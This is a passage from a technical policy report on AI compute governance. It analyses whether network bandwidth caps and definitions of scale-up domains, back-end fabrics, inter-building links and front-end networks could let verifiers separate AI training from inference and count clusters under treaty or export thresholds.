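Low-communication training weakens any bandwidth threshold further. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the accumulated change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) collects the early results. A model with 150 million parameters did about as well with one exchange every 500 steps as with one at every step, while a model with 1.1 billion lost a little quality with one every 125 steps and more with one every 500. Another team compressed gradients 117-fold during fine-tuning without losing quality. Scher and Thiergart multiply a hundredfold reduction from each technique to get a 10,000-fold reduction, which they call a rough estimate. In the rack example, one exchange every 500 steps means one every 83 minutes. Even 25 Gb/s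 per rack, the figure in the draft treaty, would then reduce the run's speed by only about 15 percent. These tests used models hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek's, so the loss of quality at full scale is uncertain. Any bandwidth limit low enough to rule out such training would be inconvenient for the people running a data center.

### A limit that would allow inference and block training

If training needs much more bandwidth than inference (running a finished model), an operator could prove that it isn't training by accepting a low cap on its links. Scher and Thiergart worked out such a cap in 2024. They considered training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on "pods" of 128 H100s, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between pods. The model's gradients come to about 812 GB, so at 6.2 seconds per step, each pod has to send and receive 131 GB/s. They assumed that each pod sends its gradients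 once, to a central server that returns the average. Passing the gradients around a ring of many pods instead would double the figure.

The inference estimate covers only the text that goes in and out. A pod that reads 40,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits per token, needs 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s), about 1.5 million times less than training. The training estimate falls to 13.1 megabytes per second if low-communication methods send a hundredth of the data in each exchange and make a hundredth as many exchanges. A cap of 1 megabit per second, or 125 KB/s, would still slow such a run about a hundredfold and leave enough bandwidth for the inference text.

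They also checked pipeline parallelism, since it sends less data than gradient synchronization when batches are small. With 128 pods in a row and a model designed to keep traffic low, the cap would let through 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression cut the traffic a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than it was for Llama.

A cap this low hinders the operator, since loading Llama's parameters through it would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch that opens a fast connection periodically, for example every 48 hours. At 6.2 seconds per step, 48 hours is about 28,000 steps, far more than the 500 between exchanges in the DiLoCo tests, so the open periods would be of little use for training by known methods.

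Their figures were illustrative, and other proposals differ. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, judges that governments could securely implement bandwidth limiters as low as 100 kilobits per second with a year's notice. That is 12.5 KB/s, less than Scher and Thiergart's estimate for the text traffic of a single pod.

### The prototype of July 2026

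Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on hardware in a project supervised by Aaron Scher, who is also first author of the draft treaty. They rented two servers with two A100 accelerators each and connected them by one 100 Gb/s Ethernet link without RDMA. A small program on each server counted the bytes that crossed the link and sent the totals to a database every 15 seconds.

Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s while fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, and about 1 GB/s in a separate comparison. For inference, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answering text requests produced about 10 kB/s. Image generation produced the most inference traffic, peaking at 700 kB/s with one request every two seconds. Video generation took more computation per request but produced less traffic. The limit proposed from these results is 1 MB/s between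 servers, eight times Scher and Thiergart's figure. The verifier can enforce it as a hard cap or use it as an alarm, with a second alarm at 2 GB in an hour.

They also tried to get around the alarm with DiLoCo, using one exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but it arrived in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which set off the alarm. An operator could spread the bursts out, but at 1 MB/s each exchange of the model's 16 GB of parameters would take 4.4 hours. A hard cap at that rate would therefore still slow this run unless 500 steps took about that long or the operator compressed the data. Compared with Scher and Thiergart's allowance of 13.1 MB/s for a well-compressed run, however, a 1 MB/s cap slows training only 13-fold.

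Loading a model exceeded the limit here too. At 1 MB/s, 70 billion parameters of two bytes each would take 39 hours to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest counting traffic over longer periods, permitting rare bursts, or sending the parameters through a server that the verifier trusts. They point out that loading moves data in only one direction, while training sends it both ways.

The experiment shows that the measurement is easy to set up, but it makes the gap between training and inference look wider than it may be in practice. The training method split the parameters across all four accelerators and gathered them over the link on every pass, so the link carried parameters as well as gradients. During inference, the language model ran on a single server, so none of its internal traffic had to cross the link, although one of the report's captions uses the term "distributed inference".

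The authors acknowledge most of the weaknesses. They call the software "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the operator's own machines. An operator could send data between two of the 15-second samples and trigger only the hourly alarm. The program monitored only the main Ethernet port and the connections inside each server, not other network adapters or the management network. The authors did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large amounts of text and learns from the results, or LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the parameters. Both send less data between servers than full training does.

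The 1 MB/s limit may also be too low for a modern rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 accelerators serving DeepSeek-R1 at up to 10,000 tokens per second each would exchange about 1.4 MB/s of text. Image generation at one request per second would probably exceed the limit as well.

### Inference that spreads over many servers

This approach assumes that copies of a model don't need to communicate with each other during inference and that no copy is split across the bandwidth-limited link. Large operators increasingly spread each copy over many servers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek runs its models on groups of 32 accelerators for reading prompts and 144 for writing answers, connected by 400 Gb/s InfiniBand. The experts are spread over all 18 servers that hold the 144 accelerators. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek sends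 all expert traffic through the RDMA adapters during inference to leave the accelerators free to compute.

They also give a formula for that traffic. Each token goes to nine experts per layer, as about 7,000 numbers of one byte on the way out and two bytes on the way back. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second for each eight-accelerator server, in a test with 12 servers. Together these give a rough figure:

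3 bytes × 9 × 7,000 = 189 kB per token in each layer

189 kB × 61 layers = 11.5 MB per token

11.5 MB × 22,300 tokens per second ÷ 8 accelerators = 32 GB/s per accelerator

The true rate between servers is somewhat lower because some of a token's experts sit in the same server. The SGLang Team's number formats may also differ from DeepSeek's. But the rate is still far above the 3.7 GB/s per accelerator that the racks in the training example need if they spread their exchange over a ten-second step. Each token causes millions of times as much traffic inside the data center as the two bytes of text that leave it.

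A second kind of traffic comes from splitting the two phases of inference. While a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache (KV cache), so it doesn't have to recompute them for each word of the answer. Many operators read prompts on one set of accelerators and write answers on another, and the cache has to move between them. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calls this split the standard architecture for large-scale serving. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) puts the cache for a 4,000-token prompt at 1.3 GB for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.27 GB for DeepSeek-V3. Moving the larger cache takes 26 milliseconds at 400 Gb/s. Under a cap of 1 MB/s, the user would wait 22 minutes for the first word of the answer.

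AI agents that write code make the transfers larger. Yoon and Yu studied recorded sessions in which a typical turn adds 1,100 tokens to a context of 67,000. The accelerators compute only the new tokens, but if other machines generate the answer, the whole cache has to move in the short time that computation takes. From computing times they measured on four accelerators, Yoon and Yu estimate a median demand of 28.6 GB/s per H100 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This figure is for turns whose cache moves. In their model, an operator who keeps each session on the same machines would move only 7.6 percent of turns. In one application from a production record published by Alibaba, moving the cache typically took about as long as processing the prompt.

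Such traffic can leave the building. *Prefill-as-a-Service* calculates from measurements on eight-H200 servers that 512 H200s would send 3.8 Tb/s of cache data when running MiniMax-M2.5, a model with a conventional design. Two halls of any size need 1.1 Tb/s to exchange DeepSeek's gradients once every ten seconds. Newer designs shrink the cache considerably. In a case study with a trillion-parameter Moonshot model, 32 accelerators sent an average of 13 Gb/s to a second cluster, based on measured computing times and a model of the traffic. But cache traffic grows with the number of accelerators and gradient traffic doesn't, so in a large enough data center even the newer designs send more cache data than the gradient exchange requires. The paper estimates 1.8 Tb/s for 10,000 accelerators. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) calculates that 37 requests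 per second fill a 400 Gb/s link between sites, for a 70-billion-parameter model and prompts of 4,000 tokens. About 110 requests per second would therefore fill the three ports that are enough to train across two halls.

| Activity | Gb/s out of the group per accelerator | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, experts spread over 12 servers | up to 257 | SGLang Team's throughput and DeepSeek's formula |
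| Inference, cache transfer for coding agents | 229 | Yoon and Yu, for turns that move |
| Training, many racks with one copy each | 30 | 671 billion parameters, 10-second step |
| Inference, cache transfer, conventional model | 7.5 | *Prefill-as-a-Service*, 32,000-token prompts |
| Inference, cache transfer, newer design | 0.4 | *Prefill-as-a-Service*, case study |
| Training, two halls of 10,000 | 0.1 | 671 billion parameters, 10-second step |
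| Inference, whole model in one server | 0.00004 | Sarbakysh and Moskvin |

No single rate in this table separates training from inference. A very low rate is good evidence against ordinary training across the link, but a high rate is consistent with either. A verifier who finds a busy 10 Tb/s connection between two halls can conclude that the halls could be used together for training, but needs other evidence to tell whether they are.

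The premise is more plausible if the limit applies at the edge of a whole serving unit. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) tests an expert exchange that stays on NVLink inside a GB200 rack, so a limit at the rack's edge would not affect it. NVIDIA says a single GB300 tray can hold a model of up to 1,920 billion parameters at four bits each. An operator could therefore serve a model of DeepSeek's size from one tray, though probably less efficiently than from a rack. If both phases of inference run inside the same rack, little more than text has to leave it.

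A tight limit would prevent the operator from sharing caches between racks. *CALVO* (2026) describes how providers now pool spare memory across servers to share caches, and predicts that such "network-intensive" inference will become a mainstream workload. The limit would also prevent Moonshot's two-cluster arrangement, which raised throughput by about 15 percent at equal cost. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) calculates that data centers already have enough bandwidth to move caches without a bottleneck, so operators have little reason to avoid doing so unless a rule stops them.

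## Scale-up domains, back-end fabrics and links between buildings

An attestation rule has to count links that would let accelerators train together if the operator chose to use them that way. A high data rate on a link is consistent with both training and inference, so a rule that required proof of training would count very few links. A scale-up domain always has enough bandwidth for training, a back-end fabric nearly always does, and a link between buildings does if the operator has installed enough capacity. It is harder to say where each of these networks ends.

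### How large scale-up domains are

Inside a scale-up domain, each accelerator can read and write the others' memory almost as if it were its own, without sending messages through a network adapter. Developers can therefore split a single layer of a model across the whole domain. NVIDIA describes the 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72 as one giant GPU.

The domain is the smallest unit that makes sense to count, because an operator can divide it in software without removing a cable. AMD's rack-sized Helios, which also holds 72 accelerators, offers "vPods" that split the domain into isolated environments for different workloads. Google calls its scale-up domains pods and rents out "slices" of them, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. If a rule accepted these partitions as boundaries, the operator of a Helios rack could declare nine clusters of eight accelerators and merge them again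 the next day.

The rule should therefore count every accelerator in the domain, but even that number can be ambiguous. A pod of Google's TPU 8i accelerators (TPU stands for tensor processing unit) has 36 groups of eight boards, with four chips on each board, for a total of 1,152 chips. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the number of active chips as up to 1,024. The other 128 may be spares. An operator could honestly report either number, so a declaration form should ask for both.

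The sizes below for NVIDIA, AMD and Google machines come from the vendors' pages. Those for Huawei's newer machines come from TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025), and the planned release dates come from Converge Digest. BestHub's *How Huawei's New Atlas Supernodes Redefine AI Compute Power* explains that Huawei's CloudMatrix384 runs on a machine called the Atlas 900. Huawei (2025) reports that it had shipped more than 300 of these machines.

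| System | Accelerators in one scale-up domain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 and Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | on sale |
| AMD Helios | 72 | AMD presented its networks in July 2026 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 144 | planned |
| Huawei Atlas 900 (CloudMatrix384) | 384 | in use |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 | planned |
| Google TPU 8i | 1,024 active, 1,152 in total | "coming soon" |
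| NVIDIA NVL1152 | 1,152 | planned |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 | planned for late 2026 |
| Google Ironwood | 9,216 | on sale |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | "coming soon" |
| Huawei Atlas 960 | 15,488 | planned for late 2027 |

A rule that counted only scale-up links would treat 9,600 TPU 8t chips in one pod as a single cluster and 9,600 Vera Rubin GPUs as more than 130 clusters. The two installations differ far less than that in what they can train.

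The sizes also don't show how tightly the accelerators connect. In a GB300 or a Helios rack, each accelerator reaches every other through a single switch, and half of the rack can send to the other half at full speed. The TPU 8t uses a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose edges wrap around, in which each chip links to six neighbours and data for a distant chip passes through others on the way. Gupta and Mugazambi give the example of 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus, where data can need up to 16 hops. Cutting that grid in half across its long side severs 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 of its 3,072 links. If all 512 chips on one side send to the other side at once, each gets a quarter of one link's capacity, or 1/24 of its own total rate. Cut bandwidth inside a large torus can therefore be low relative to the speed of its chips. Low cut bandwidth is no reason to leave a large torus out, since Google built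 the TPU 8t for large-scale training.

### Product names and brochure figures

A drafter can't reliably read the size of a domain from the product's name, because NVIDIA has changed what the number in the name means. NVIDIA renamed the Vera Rubin NVL144 the NVL72. Lockwood's notes on the Rubin GPU explain that the earlier name counted dies, the separate pieces of silicon in a GPU. Each Rubin GPU has two dies, so 72 GPUs have 144.

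The number 576 is even more ambiguous, because a declaration that mentions it could refer to one NVLink domain of 144 GPUs, one domain of 576, or eight domains of 72. NVIDIA first used "NVL576" in 2025 for a machine with 144 GPUs of four dies each, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026). It now uses the name for eight racks of 72 GPUs in a single NVLink domain. Eight ordinary NVL72 racks also hold 576 GPUs, and NVIDIA sells them together as its largest DGX SuperPOD with Vera Rubin, but each rack in that product remains its own domain, according to Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 becomes the backbone of Rubin rack scale AI architecture*. The rule should say whether one accelerator means one package or one die.

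Published speeds change too. NVIDIA's announcement of the Vera Rubin machine gave its NVLink rate as 3.6 TB/s per GPU and 260 TB/s per rack. The NVIDIA product page now lists 3 TB/s and 216 TB/s, about a sixth less. The same page lists a "networking bandwidth" of 0.45 TB/s per GPU for both directions, or 1,800 Gb/s in each direction. The back-end supplies 1,600 Gb/s of that, and the remaining 200 Gb/s matches each GPU's share of the tray's front-end adapter. The figure therefore seems to combine two networks that rule-writers may want to treat differently. An operator who declared it as back-end bandwidth would overstate that bandwidth by an eighth.

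### Where a scale-up domain ends

Scale-up domains have mostly ended at the rack because signals weaken quickly in copper cable. In the talk *Scaling Fabric Technologies for AI Clusters*, AMD engineer Vallis (2025) says that a signal loses 17.75 decibels over two metres of a common copper cable, which leaves less than 2 percent of its power. In the multimode fibre he uses for comparison, a signal loses about half its power over a kilometre.

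Switches impose a second limit. If every accelerator connects to every switch, the number of ports on a switch sets the size of the domain. A second layer of switches allows a larger domain, but in Vallis's example with 144 accelerators it triples the number of switches and adds 10,368 electrical lanes, doubling the total. Optical cables are expensive and fail more often than copper. For a hypothetical domain of 288 accelerators, Vallis calculates that the plug-in optical modules alone would cost $18 million and that one would fail about every nine days.

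These are engineering and cost limits, and vendors are starting to pass them. NVIDIA's planned NVL576 has a second layer of NVLink, with copper and direct optical connections. NVIDIA already runs an internal prototype built from GB200 parts. Huawei's Atlas 950 has 128 cabinets of accelerators and 32 of communication equipment, and covers about 1,000 square metres, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. Google connects the groups in a TPU 8i pod through optical circuit switches, which redirect light from one fibre to another. These switches can change a connection without anyone moving a cable, so the edge of a pod may depend partly on the switch settings.

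A rule can't identify scale-up links by the name of their technology either. A rule that defined them as "NVLink" would miss Helios, which uses UALoE, a scale-up protocol that runs over Ethernet. A rule that treated all Ethernet as back-end or front-end would misclassify the fastest links in Helios. In *The Many Facets of AI Fabrics*, the switch maker Arista also promotes Ethernet for scale-up links, as an open alternative to vendors' own interconnects.

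NVIDIA also has a rack, the MGX ETL, that holds up to 256 Rubin GPUs in servers of eight. NVLink joins the eight GPUs in each server, and a copper Ethernet backplane with the same shape as the NVL72's NVLink backplane joins the servers. This Ethernet network serves as a back-end fabric because it connects up to 32 scale-up domains, unlike the Ethernet inside a Helios rack, which is a scale-up network for 72 accelerators.

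Fibre used to be a useful sign that a link was not part of a scale-up domain, but this is changing as well. AMD, Broadcom and NVIDIA are working with Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on a common optical layer for scale-up links (Tom's Hardware, *AMD, Broadcom, and Nvidia join hyperscalers to define optical scale-up interconnect*). It would carry either NVLink or its rival UALink, starting at 200 Gb/s in each direction and eventually reaching 3.2 Tb/s per fibre. An inspector couldn't tell from the fibre which protocol it carried.

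Huawei's design makes the two networks even harder to distinguish. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Huawei designed a single specification, UnifiedBus, to link more than 10,000 accelerators in one SuperPoD and up to a million in a "SuperCluster" of many SuperPoDs. A definition that named UnifiedBus as a scale-up technology might cover one SuperPoD or a whole site.

A definition based on speed would avoid these problems. For each accelerator, the rule could add up the data rates of its ports on each network and select the network with the highest total. The scale-up domain would then be all the accelerators that can reach one another through that network alone. This gives a domain of 72 accelerators for Helios, eight for a server in an MGX ETL rack and 9,600 for a TPU 8t pod. If a Huawei SuperCluster used UnifiedBus throughout, it would count as one domain of half a million accelerators,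 which is sensible for a rule about training.

The definition works as long as one network is clearly the fastest. NVLink runs at nine times the back-end rate in a GB300 and 7.5 times in a Vera Rubin NVL72. In Helios, the scale-up links run at about six times the 2.4 Tb/s that AMD offers for the back-end, assuming AMD's 260 TB/s total counts both directions. If the gap keeps narrowing, the distinction will matter less for a rule that counts both networks.

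### Why scale-up links alone are not enough

Scale-up links are the easiest to justify counting, because 72 accelerators on NVLink can clearly work on one model. Even a single tray can exceed a strict limit. NVIDIA's product page lists a Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the four GPUs in a tray equal 16.2 H100s, just over the draft treaty's limit of 16.

Exempting domains on the grounds that they exist only for inference would let an operator leave out chips that can train. Google calls the TPU 8i its system for sampling, serving and reasoning, but Gupta and Mugazambi also recommend it for post-training, the later stages of training, and say that both new TPUs support the full life cycle of a model. The case for an exemption is stronger for NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips that NVIDIA describes as an inference accelerator. Its chips have only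 the small, fast memory built into them, though their direct links can continue from rack to rack. A drafter who wanted to exempt such hardware could do so by chip type, without changing the definition of a link.

A scale-up rule's main weakness is that it would rarely cover a large cluster outside Google. A TPU 8t pod peaks at 9,600 × 12.6 × 10^15, or 1.2 × 10^20, operations per second at 4-bit precision, so a single domain can pass the 10^20 threshold in the US definitions. A Vera Rubin rack reaches about a fortieth of that threshold at its 4-bit training rate. Converge Digest lists the Atlas 950 at 8 × 10^18 operations per second at 8-bit precision, less than a tenth of the threshold, but the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which joins 64 of these domains, reaches 5.2 × 10^20. To cover such clusters, a rule has to count the networks between domains.

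### How a back-end fabric connects racks

A single switch has too few ports to serve thousands of accelerators, so engineers build a back-end fabric in layers. Each accelerator's network adapter connects to a leaf switch, and the leaves connect to one another through a layer of spine switches. One of the two designs in AMD's cost comparison for 32,000 accelerators has 1,000 leaf switches and 500 spine switches, each with 128 ports. Every accelerator uses two leaf ports, so the accelerators take up 64,000 of the 128,000 leaf ports. The other 64,000 connect to the 64,000 ports on the spines.

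The leaves have as much bandwidth towards the spines as towards the accelerators, so all the accelerators can send at full speed at once. This makes the fabric non-blocking. An operator can save money by oversubscribing the network, which means giving the leaves less bandwidth towards the spines. AMD's *Reference Network Design Architecture* (2025) defines the oversubscription ratio as the lower layer's bandwidth demand divided by the upper layer's capacity. At a ratio of 120 percent, the network is 20 percent oversubscribed. At 200 percent, each accelerator gets half its port speed when all of them send to other leaves at once.

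An operator could convincingly argue that an oversubscribed layer marks the end of a cluster only if the ratio were extreme. Take two halls of 10,000 accelerators each, with 800 Gb/s per accelerator. A non-blocking fabric would carry 8,000 Tb/s between them in each direction. To combine the gradients of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 in one second, the halls need 10.7 Tb/s. The operator would have to oversubscribe the connection about 750 to 1 before the exchange took longer than a second. Oversubscribing it 10 to 1 would save a lot on switches and still leave about 75 times the bandwidth the halls need.

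How servers connect to the leaves also affects the count. In the design AMD calls a tree, all of a server's adapters connect to the same leaf. In a rail design, the first adapter of every server connects to one set of switches, the second adapter to another set, and so on. A rail is the group of accelerators that have the same position in their servers. Rail wiring suits gradient synchronization, which mostly stays within a rail. Data that has to change rails goes through the spine or crosses inside the server over the scale-up links.

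Suppose an operator with 256 servers of eight accelerators each built the rails but left out the spine layer that joins them. The back-end would then be eight separate networks, each connecting one accelerator from every server. A test that followed only the back-end cables would count eight clusters of 256 accelerators. Yet all 2,048 could train one model, because data can move between rails over the scale-up links inside any server. A counting test therefore has to follow scale-up and back-end links together, or it can count one working cluster as several.

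### Two planes that meet at the network card

NVIDIA's design for the GB300 creates a similar problem. Each GPU's network card divides its 800 Gb/s into two 400 Gb/s connections, which lead to different leaf switches. Each leaf belongs to its own fabric, or plane, with its own spines, and no cable joins the two planes. NVIDIA gives two reasons for this. If one plane fails, the other keeps working at half the total bandwidth. And because a switch can offer twice as many ports at half the speed, the operator can connect more accelerators with fewer layers of switches. Each plane can grow to 1,024 connections.

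The two planes meet only at the network cards, which present them to each GPU as a single 800 Gb/s connection. An inspector who starts at a switch in one plane and follows every cable to other switches will therefore never reach the other plane. In an eight-rack installation, the inspector would find two separate networks with 576 connections each, both serving the same 576 GPUs. An inspector who counted networks by their switches could list two clusters, or could add the connections together and report 1,152 accelerators.

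NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about what divides the traffic between the planes. One passage attributes this to NCCL, a software library that runs on the server, and another to the card's hardware. This matters to a verifier who relies on reports from the servers, because a server's software may detect only one network if the card divides the traffic, but has to recognize both planes if NCCL does.

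Splitting a network into planes can also bring the speed of each link below a legal threshold. Each half of a GB300's connection runs at 400 Gb/s, which still exceeds the 300 Gb/s in the Commerce proposal. But in the MGX ETL rack, NVIDIA spreads lanes of 200 Gb/s over several switches. An accelerator could have 800 Gb/s or more in total even though no lane reaches 300 Gb/s. An operator who applied the threshold to each lane could conclude that the rack has no qualifying network.

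Google's new back-end fabric also has several planes, each with its own control system (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026, *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*), and Arista sells the same kind of design. Operators choose it for reliability and size, so a rule shouldn't treat it as suspicious. The rule should treat all planes that serve the same accelerators as one network, add their bandwidth together and count each accelerator once.

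### What a back-end fabric shows about its use

The case for counting the back-end rests on its purpose and price. In AMD's comparison, which uses outside price estimates, the switches, cables and optics for 32,000 accelerators cost $93 million for AMD's design and $124 million for the competing one, or roughly $2,900 to $3,900 per accelerator. An operator is unlikely to spend this much unless the accelerators have to exchange a great deal of data.

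But the data crossing these networks may come from inference rather than training. Siman-Tov and Singh present Google's Virgo fabric as a network for both distributed training and serving. AMD likewise says that operators spread work across racks both to train frontier models and to serve millions of users. In NVIDIA's larger Vera Rubin installation, a "POD" of 40 racks, networking racks connect GPUs to storage for the key-value cache and to CPU racks that run AI agents.

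Counting the back-end therefore measures an operator's capacity to train, not whether it has trained a model. Capacity is the right measure for a rule that requires operators to register large clusters, because the operator of an inference site can start a training run without buying another switch. Enforcing a ban or tax on training instead requires evidence of what the accelerators did, and an inference provider would have good reason to object if its switches alone made it liable.

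A narrower rule could exempt fabrics that an operator uses only for inference, but it would be hard to write. The exemption would have to depend on current use, which can change within minutes, or on network design, which is often the same for training and inference. A safer rule would count these fabrics and let the operator state in the declaration that the site serves finished models. The verifier can then decide how much evidence to ask for.

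### Extending a fabric to other buildings

Operators extend training across buildings mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Koley and Singh (2026) explain in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that moving electrical power to a site is much harder than moving data over fibre. Google therefore places data centers where it can get power and spreads AI work over several campuses.

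An operator can connect buildings on a campus by adding another layer of switches above the spines and running fibre from it to each building. AMD recommends some of its three-layer designs for "campus-style" deployments. The accelerators and their network cards stay the same, and AMD sells one card, the Vulcano 800, for both back-end fabrics and links between data centers. Inspecting the servers therefore wouldn't show whether the fabric continues into another building. The inspector would have to look at the upper switches and the fibre that leaves the hall.

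Longer links need different equipment because of delay. Light takes about five microseconds to travel one kilometre in fibre. If a switch at the far end gets too much traffic, its signal to stop takes just as long to reach the sender, which keeps transmitting in the meantime. Arista's switches for long links have large memories, called deep buffers, to hold that data. A deep-buffer switch isn't proof of a long link, though, since AMD also recommends such switches to handle congestion inside large clusters.

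| Length of fibre | Delay out and back | Data in flight on an 800 Gb/s port | Delay as a share of a 10-second training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.01 ms | 1 MB | 0.0001 percent |
| 100 km | 1 ms | 100 MB | 0.01 percent |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 1 GB | 0.1 percent |

Two sites that combine their gradients have to wait for at least one such round trip in each training step. Even at 1,000 km, the wait adds almost no time to the step, provided that the software sends the gradients in large pieces and the link has enough bandwidth. Tensor parallelism exchanges data too often to be practical with such a delay. Distance therefore affects how an operator divides the work between sites, but a distance limit in a rule would not separate sites that can train together from sites that can't.

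According to Siman-Tov and Singh, one of Google's Virgo fabrics can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips, with 47 petabits per second (47,000 Tb/s) between its two halves. That is about 4,400 times the 10.7 Tb/s that two groups need to combine DeepSeek's gradients in one second. The 47,000 Tb/s comes to 700 Gb/s for each of the 67,000 chips in one half, or 350 Gb/s if Google added both directions together. The two engineers don't say whether it did. Koley and Singh write that the fabric can also extend across several data centers.

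Google also trains across separate sites, over other networks. Siman-Tov and Singh say that Jupiter, Google's front-end network, connects multiple sites for very large training runs. Koley and Singh describe how Google tuned its wide area network, which links its campuses over long distances, for AI work across sites. With Google's software, they expect performance to grow almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to a million TPU 8t chips in one logical cluster. A million chips would need at least eight of the largest Virgo fabrics. If a rule counted only the back-end, Google could declare eight or more clusters for what its own engineers describe as one.

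These are a vendor's statements about a chip that Google Cloud still lists as "coming soon", and they don't document a particular training run. Neither account gives the distance or delay between the sites, or the bandwidth available for training between campuses, so a drafter can't use them to set a threshold. A rule would have to require operators to report these figures for every pair of sites.

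### When a link between buildings should count

A link between the back-end switches of two buildings should count as part of the back-end, whatever its length. Back-end switches carry little besides traffic between accelerators, so an operator has few reasons to join them except to connect accelerators across buildings. Under this rule, Meta's five buildings with 83,000 accelerators would form one cluster if their back-end fabrics connect. The same rule would apply to separate halls.

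The rule should exempt the links between two buildings only if their total bandwidth is so low that, when training together, the buildings would spend nearly all their time waiting for data from each other. The exception has to be narrow because a single 400 Gb/s fibre would let two large halls train together at a quarter to a third of full speed.

Links that run through a front-end or wide area network are harder to judge, because operators have many other reasons to buy them. Google sells customers a connection for moving training data from their own sites or from other clouds, in increments of 3.2 Tb/s. Koley and Singh calculate that moving a petabyte takes 0.7 hours at 3.2 Tb/s, compared with 22.2 hours at 100 Gb/s. A full set of DeepSeek's gradients would take 3.4 seconds at the same speed. A customer who bought the connection only to deliver data would therefore have enough bandwidth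 to train a model across it.

The capacity of such a network can also exceed what one training run could get. Many customers share Google's wide area network, and its traffic grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025. An operator could fairly object to a test that assumed all of the capacity was available for training. But the operator decides which traffic gets priority, and a large training run is valuable enough to displace much other work.

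The rules should count two sites together when the accelerators at one can send data to those at the other fast enough for training, whichever network carries it. The test should use the bandwidth that the operator could assign to this traffic, because an operator who reserves only a small part of a link for it today can usually change that in software. Excluding wide area networks altogether would keep the count simple and prevent Google's 43 cloud regions from being counted as a single cluster, but it would also exclude the multi-site training that Google describes.

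## Front-end and storage networks that can carry training traffic

Every server in a data center has a front-end connection, and accelerators need some network to fetch their training data. If a rule counts any path fast enough for training, whichever network carries it, the size of many clusters under that rule depends on their front-end and storage networks. These are also the networks operators have the best reasons to want exempted.

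### The case on each side

The case for exempting front-end networks starts with how many machines they connect. Cloud customers expect their servers to reach one another anywhere in a region, so a transitive rule that counted front-end links could merge the whole region into one cluster. That cluster's accelerator count would rise whenever the cloud company installed accelerators in any of its buildings there, and a verifier couldn't use the count to tell which accelerators work together.

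The case for counting these networks is that they can now carry training traffic. RDMA over InfiniBand needs a dedicated fabric, but the second version of RoCE puts each RDMA message inside an ordinary internet packet, as *The Life of a Token* explains, so routers can forward it across Ethernet networks. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes an early use of RoCE on shared cloud infrastructure, in IBM's training system Vela. Accelerators in Vela read the memory of accelerators in other servers through their network cards, over Ethernet. IBM had to configure the network so that receivers could signal congestion to senders, but it didn't need a different kind of cable. Google's Jupiter, which joins sites for very large training runs, is also a front-end network.

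These networks are also fast enough for training. By the earlier estimate, GB300 racks could train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 over their front-end network at about three quarters of the speed they would reach on the back-end fabric.

### Designs that put several kinds of traffic on one network

A rule that exempts storage networks has to distinguish them from back-end fabrics, but some operators build one network for both. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearest example, a cluster of 10,000 A100 accelerators called Fire-Flyer 2, which DeepSeek designed around 2021. Each of its roughly 1,250 servers has eight accelerators and a single 200 Gb/s InfiniBand port, which carries gradients, training data and saved models. DeepSeek keeps these kinds of traffic apart with virtual lanes, which are separate queues on the same cable. If a rule had exempted every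 network used for storage, DeepSeek could have declared Fire-Flyer 2 as about 1,250 separate clusters of eight accelerators each.

One 200 Gb/s port shared by eight accelerators gives each 25 Gb/s, the same as NVIDIA's minimum at the edge of a GB300 installation. That was enough for the models of the time. When DeepSeek increased the number of accelerators training a 16-billion-parameter model from 40 to 320, it got 93 percent of the ideal speed-up, and at 640 it got 76 percent. Newer accelerators compute much faster and would spend more time waiting for data at this rate. But the Commerce proposal's 300 Gb/s threshold would have treated DeepSeek's servers as unconnected, even though the company trained language models on them.

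The network made up about 3 percent of Fire-Flyer 2's price, compared with 17 percent for the NVIDIA design that An and colleagues use as a benchmark. A cheap network is therefore poor evidence that a site can't train models. For its next generation, DeepSeek planned one network port per accelerator and considered replacing InfiniBand with RoCE. Such a network could connect 32,768 accelerators using 400 Gb/s switches in four planes.

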